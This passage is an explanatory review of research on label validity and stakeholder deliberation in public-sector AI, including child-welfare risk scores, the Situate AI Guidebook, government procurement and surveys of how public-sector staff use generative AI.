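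Suppose a county wants to estimate each child's risk if it screens the report out. It trains the model only on reports that it screened out in the past. To make these resemble all reports, it reweights them, as an agency would for a new population. Each report gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{screened out})}{P(\text{screened out} \mid x)}$$

If the county screened out half of all reports but only a fifth of those with a record like $x$, each screened-out report of that kind gets a weight of 2.5.

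The method then corrects for label error by changing the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Let $L_1$ be the penalty for a prediction if the child was harmed and $L_0$ the penalty if not. Since the county has only the label, it replaces them with

$$\tilde L_1 = \frac{(1-a)L_1 - bL_0}{1-a-b} \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde L_0 = \frac{(1-b)L_0 - aL_1}{1-a-b}$$

for children with and without a re-referral. With group A's error rates, these are $2.25L_1 - 1.25L_0$ and $1.25L_0 - 0.25L_1$. A harmed child has an even chance of re-referral, and the average of the two penalties is exactly $L_1$. An unharmed child has a one in ten chance, and the average is $L_0$. Over many cases the label errors cancel out, so the model is trained to predict harm even though the data contain only re-referrals.

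The method requires $a + b$ to be less than 1. If an agency never records the label after a certain decision, then $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, so the denominator is zero and the method cannot correct the labels.

The method also rests on four assumptions:

- The error rates are the same for everyone who received a given decision, although developers can combine the method with others that allow for differences between groups.
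- The recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision actually made.
- Every kind of case had some chance of each decision. A Pennsylvania county would have to leave out the abuse reports that the law requires it to investigate.
- Nothing missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. The authors consider this the most demanding assumption, and it is doubtful at a hotline, where screeners act on what callers tell them.

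Guerdan and colleagues tested the method in simulations where they knew the true outcomes. They used 60,000 cases and tried five combinations of error rates, with $a$ and $b$ always adding to 0.4.

| Model | Accuracy on the true outcome |
|---|---|
| Ignores label error and the decision | 47–56% |
| Has the true outcomes but ignores the decision | 60–62% |
| Allows for the decision but ignores label error | 51–75% |
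| Corrects for both, with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Corrects for both, with known error rates | 73–75% |
| Has the true outcomes and allows for the decision | 77% |

The full correction came close to the best possible result when the error rates were known. When the rates had to be estimated, it did worse in two of the five settings than a model that accounted for the decision but ignored label error, even though the anchor assumptions held exactly in these simulations.

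They also tested the method on data from a job training program and from Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, flipping some recorded outcomes at random to create label errors. When the error rates were known, the method did about as well as a model trained on the unflipped outcomes. When the rates were estimated, the result depended on the anchors. The method did well when the researchers used the overall rate and assumed that some people were at no risk. It did poorly when they assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome, because the highest estimated risk in the Oregon data was only about 85%. An agency could not detect this mistake from its own data, because that would require the true outcomes.

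These experiments show that the mathematics works for errors of a known form that the researchers introduced. Real labels may contain less regular errors. Guerdan and colleagues also warn against overlooking more basic differences between a label and the outcome that matters. They cite the difference between immediate danger and long-term risk at the hotline, which better estimates of $a$ and $b$ would not have removed.

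### How data scientists choose a label

Data scientists rarely begin with a construct and then collect data to measure it. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Devansh Saxena, Stevie Chancellor, Wu and Holstein interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen labels in past projects. They also gave each one a hypothetical task, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". Bricolage is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever is at hand.

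The data scientists weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a label required, and how easily they could use it elsewhere. They tended to be strict about performance and flexible about validity. One went ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common measure of predictive performance (0.5 is no better than chance), but none of them had a comparable number for validity.

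One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney disease, which was easier partly because the biomarkers already in the data measured nearly the same thing. The participant accepted this overlap because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about it in a model for clinical use.

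One participant's team, at a company that scored school essays, considered a model that combined several outcomes, which might have been more valid, but chose a single outcome because the code was easier to maintain. Another participant gave up a more valid measure of student engagement because engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features.

A data scientist at an online math tutoring platform wanted to know whether changes to the text helped weak readers. Resources were the main concern. Few schools shared reading scores, and more testing would have taken time from lessons. The data scientist instead estimated reading ability from how students did on an early lesson, and checked the estimates against the available scores. This was a reasonable compromise because the scores were a better measure to check against and the stakes were low.

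Only one participant described abandoning a project over validity. The model was supposed to flag patients at risk of celiac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so the data provided little information about everyone else. The model's good performance on tested patients had hidden this problem, known as selective labels.

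Guerdan and colleagues found signs in several projects of what they call "standard erosion", the gradual loosening of a requirement. They advise teams to set a minimum for each criterion before they start. They oppose making teams fix the label in advance, because people often learn what their data can measure only by working with the data. However, validity does not come as a single number, so a minimum for it is hard to set, and a team under pressure could reinterpret that minimum. The researchers interviewed only 15 people, whom they recruited through their professional networks, and none worked in child welfare.

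### Who should define what a model measures

The data scientists made most of these choices themselves, though one worked with veterinarians and another consulted former teachers. In *AI Measurement as a Stakeholder-Engaged Design Practice*, a 2025 tutorial at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Kawakami, Zhu, Holstein and nine co-organizers argued for involving more people in them. They presented measurement as a form of design that combines technical knowledge with social scientists' expertise and affected communities' experience. Other fields already do this when they measure, for example, workers' well-being or the quality of a service.

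In 2026, Kawakami listed *AI Measurement as a Participatory Design Practice*, a paper with Zhu and Holstein, as under review. According to its subtitle, the paper offers a multidisciplinary framework and research agenda.

Three of the tutorial's other organizers helped try a version of the idea on generative AI. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) held six workshops with 23 participants about "erasure", which includes language that denies a social group's existence or dismisses its suffering. Participants gave their own definitions and examples, and sorted sentences into erasure, other harmful language and harmless language. They largely agreed with a definition other researchers had written, but found gaps and unclear boundaries.

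The workshops dealt only with defining the concept, the step before building a tool to measure it, so participants needed no technical training. At a hotline, families and workers could similarly discuss what counts as harm before a data scientist picks a label. But the workshop participants were refining an existing definition and did not have the final say over it. Parents and investigators may find it much harder to agree on a definition of neglect when it affects whom the county investigates.

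## Deliberating on whether to build a tool at all, 2023–2026

The law partly determines what counts as neglect and what counts as risk. In their short position paper *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) argue that people often cannot judge a tool's validity without considering the law and agency policy around it. The five authors, including Zhu, had also written the validity framework, and they later wrote the two main studies in this section.

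To tell whether a proposed risk score captures the right kind of risk, developers need to know how the law defines risk and what rules frontline workers follow. In Allegheny County, for example, the score does not affect reports that the law requires the county to investigate. Where a high score makes investigation the default, it has more influence on the decision than it would as background information. Developers often consider these laws and rules only after they have designed or launched the tool.

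The paper cites research that treats attention to validity as an "essential first step towards ensuring the safety of AI deployments". The authors note that much of this research is theoretical and written for academics. They propose that policymakers, developers, agency leaders, frontline workers and community members discuss a tool and the policies around it at the start of a project. They leave five questions open:

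- How far can a discussion correct differences in power between, say, managers and frontline workers, and where do people need other kinds of support?
- How can people who want to invent new tools and people who want to scrutinize them work toward shared goals?
- How can an agency get local policymakers to enact the policies that a group designs?
- Could regulation overcome the incentives and pressures that keep people from frank discussion?
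- Is there a better way than deliberation to bring validity into design?

### 132 questions from agencies and advocates

In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) turned the proposal into something an agency could use. Between November 2022 and June 2023, they worked with 32 people: 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Most came from four public agencies and three advocacy groups, but some of the frontline participants were social work students with field experience. All four agencies were considering new AI tools, and at least one had already abandoned a tool.

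Each participant chose a situation, such as deciding whether to develop a particular algorithm or adopt one that someone else had built, and said what an agency ought to discuss in it. The researchers showed them other people's questions only afterward. Between sessions, the researchers merged duplicates and regrouped the list of questions, and later participants also commented on a draft of the process. This method can show which questions people in these roles think agencies neglect, but not whether answering them leads to better decisions. The researchers say that only actual use will reveal how effective the guidebook is.

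| Topic | Questions | People to include, at a minimum | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Leaders, AI practitioners, frontline workers, community members | If the tool worked perfectly, what problems might it create elsewhere? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | AI practitioners, frontline workers, community members, legal experts | Can the people affected take legal action? |
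| Data and modeling constraints | 18 | AI practitioners | Has the definition of the data changed over time? |
| Organizational governance | 24 | Leaders, AI practitioners, frontline workers | Who will monitor the tool, and how does that team fall short of the ideal one? |

Some questions appear under more than one topic, so there are fewer than 132 distinct ones. The authors wanted to avoid prompting yes-or-no answers, which can reduce a discussion to a compliance exercise, but many of the questions can still be answered yes or no, including "Can we mitigate biases in the model?"

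Validity no longer has its own section, as it did in the earlier five-part protocol. Construct validity comes up mainly under goals, where the group has to explain how it would measure an aim such as child safety. The legal questions, such as whether the group knows which design decisions the law already settles, follow up on the position paper's argument.

### A fraud detector in four stages

One developer recalled that agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The developer found it hard to learn what problem the leaders wanted to solve, and felt they saw the model as "this cool thing we could do". The team tried to talk them out of it because the model would raise many false alarms and fraud investigations are intrusive.

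The guidebook's suggested process has four stages. Here is how they might have gone for this proposal, with invented figures and answers.

In the first stage, a facilitator appointed by the agency chooses the topics and the participants. For a fraud model, the participants would include a lawyer and the investigators who would receive the referrals, as well as leaders and developers.

The group then meets to discuss the questions. The authors recommend 19 of the 52 questions on goals to fit the discussion into a workshop, and attendees can add or substitute others. One question on the full list is how rare the event is and how reliably a model could predict it. Suppose 1% of an agency's 10,000 cases are fraudulent, and a model would catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 10% of the honest cases. It would refer 90 fraudulent cases and 990 honest ones, so about 92% of the referrals would be wrong.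 For at least half of the referrals to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of honest cases.

The facilitator writes down disagreements and questions the group cannot yet answer. Here, nobody knows the true fraud rate because the agency has investigated only cases that already looked suspicious.

In the third stage, the facilitator fills in a report template with the group's recommendation, the main reasons for it, any follow-up tasks, and the main counterarguments with a response to each. This group might recommend against the model and plan to check a random sample of cases to estimate the fraud rate. A leader could object that 1,080 random checks would find only about 11 frauds, while the model would find eight times as many. The group might respond that the agency would still investigate 990 honest people and doesn't have enough investigators.

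Finally, the agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum where people can comment anonymously. It then tells the public what it will do about their concerns.

According to Kawakami and colleagues, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had used its fraud detection system, MiDAS, for more than two years before it realized that over 90% of the flags were false. An agency can estimate referrals before writing any code, though this would not expose every fault in such a system.

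The researchers originally planned to require everyone in the workshop to agree on the recommendation. Participants considered this impractical because people in an agency have different values and goals. They also thought it unnecessary, since they mainly wanted to understand their strongest disagreements and then change the tool's purpose or design. Dropping the requirement probably makes the process easier to adopt, but it also means frontline workers cannot block a tool. The report records their objections, and the decision stays with whoever already had the power to make it.

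### Who can stop a project

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, examined who has that power. The title comes from Laura Nader, who in 1972 urged fellow anthropologists to "study up" by examining powerful people. The researchers interviewed 16 people at three agencies, 12 of them agency leaders or research and development staff. The interviews were part of the same research as the guidebook, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

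One agency had already built a risk score for child maltreatment reports when a director prevented its launch. The director, who belonged to a minority group, had been a teenage parent and had once had to deal with child services, doubted that the score would have helped then. A manager of the agency's AI developers thought it would have helped by rating the family as extremely low risk. Participants said that successive leaders, and even leaders serving at the same time, held opposing views of AI, so whether a tool went ahead could depend on who was in charge.

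Most leaders and developers favored more use of AI. They tended to think frontline workers objected because they did not understand the technology or feared for their jobs. The frontline workers had other concerns. One, who had helped pilot a tool, said it would work only if staff entered data consistently, and that people who called this as easy as pushing a button did not understand the job. Frontline workers usually joined the process at the pilot stage, too late to influence what the model predicted or whether they could depart from its advice.

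Agencies also face outside pressure. A city official described a tool the city had bought to rate road conditions. A council member noticed that investment was going to some of the wealthiest neighborhoods because of its scores, but the vendor refused to explain the scores, calling the information proprietary. The official said the city had little power to insist on openness in contracts because companies could sell to someone else. Vendors also added AI features to existing software through updates, without telling the city.

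Another worry was how scores would be used in court. A frontline worker had tested a tool for deciding when children in care could return to their parents. The worker feared that an attorney would use a favorable score to argue for sending children home when staff knew of violence or drug use there. Some attorneys had advised agencies not to build tools at all, because the scores could become evidence in a lawsuit. One leader avoided attorneys because they "only consider the risks and not the benefits". Avoiding them makes it harder to have the early legal discussion that the position paper recommends.

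Governments buy most of their AI from vendors, so the road tool is more typical than the fraud model. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Heidari and others interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that decades-old purchasing laws and habits help determine which tools a city buys and who has power over them. An agency buying a tool has the most leverage before it signs the contract, so it would need to work through the guidebook's questions by then.

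### Who takes part

Community advocates were the largest group of contributors to the guidebook, but its current version is designed for discussions among agency staff. For two of its four topics, the guidebook lists community members among the people whose expertise is needed, yet its suggested process calls for public comment only after the group has written its recommendation. One advocate warned about feedback that arrives when "the tool is already created".

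Advocates asked agencies to pay community members for their time, offer both meetings and online forums, and report back on what happened. Some agencies have gone further than the guidebook. One in *Studying Up Public Sector AI* got advice on the ethics of its tools from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a program to bring people affected by AI decisions into government oversight. It would be modeled on a Food and Drug Administration program that trains patients to take part in overseeing drugs.

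Workers who are included in deliberations may still not speak freely. One frontline worker said that colleagues in a pilot had used the tool without really evaluating it. They may have feared insulting the developers, lacked time, or not understood what feedback the developers wanted. Another suggested that frontline workers first meet on their own and write down their concerns. This worker also wanted attendance to be compulsory, because a voluntary workshop might miss busy people and those with marginalized identities. The researchers who developed the guidebook suggest testing different arrangements.

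The four agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but no study of a pilot appears in Kawakami's list of publications or among the journal and conference papers in Zhu's June 2026 CV. An agency may have used the questions without publishing anything, but the evidence for the guidebook still comes from the design sessions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, organizations including the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Roosevelt Institute have consulted Kawakami about her work on public-sector AI.

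### Federal rules and help for local agencies

No US rule required agencies to document early deliberation about AI when the guidebook came out. The main federal policy in 2026 is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to federal departments and agencies. It requires agencies to test a tool and complete an impact assessment before deploying it for a high-impact use. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that also required risk assessments and safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new version as similar in some respects but more flexible, leaving more decisions to each agency.

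A companion memorandum covers purchases. The National Law Review reports that it applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025. These contracts must bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial or publicly available AI without explicit consent, and must state clearly who owns what.

A federal agency can meet the testing and assessment requirements after building a tool, when it has already spent the money and has a reason to continue. The Federation of American Scientists also found that agencies had trouble deciding when in the purchasing process to assess risks. The memoranda do not govern how a county hotline or a city roads department chooses its tools.

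In a 2025 policy memo with the Federation of American Scientists, Kawakami, Zhu and Holstein proposed a federal center of excellence to expand state and local governments' capacity to buy and use AI. The center would address a complaint from a city official in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, who said that many AI guidelines assume staff that cities do not have, such as algorithm auditors. It could give a local agency the expertise to question a vendor, but expertise alone would not oblige the agency to hold a discussion or listen to its frontline workers.

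### When staff adopt AI before their agency does

The guidebook's process starts with a proposal, but staff can use a chatbot without submitting one. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026).

| | Workers who have used generative AI at work | Workers who say their organization has adopted AI |
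|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| European Union (seven countries) | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

The survey may overstate use because its participants came from an online research panel and the researchers did not weight the results to match each country's public workforce. The gap between workers and organizations is harder to dismiss, and it may be larger than reported because the second column covers AI of any kind.

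Early deliberation still suits the tools in the earlier field studies, because a hotline worker cannot introduce a county-wide risk score alone. An agency can no longer decide whether staff start using generative AI, but it can decide which tasks to allow and whether to provide an approved tool. Esnaashari and colleagues found that people used generative AI mostly for emails and documents and least for direct work with the public. An agency could focus its discussion on the uses that affect decisions about people.

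Relatively few workers in social welfare and housing used generative AI, but those who did often used it for meeting minutes. If those minutes enter case files, a predictive model may later be trained on records that a chatbot helped write. A group discussing a new risk score could raise this issue under the guidebook's questions about how consistently staff have collected the data.

Some participants in the guidebook study wanted a less formal version. One agency leader hoped that any employee could consult the questions in everyday conversation, choosing which to discuss and with whom. Informal use would fit the way staff take up chatbots better than a formal workshop, but staff would have to know that the questions exist. More than half of the survey's respondents said they lacked guidance on AI, and only 8% of UK respondents had heard of their government's framework for generative AI,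 published a year earlier. Esnaashari and colleagues recommend spreading guidance through supervisors and training, and attaching it to the tools people already use.
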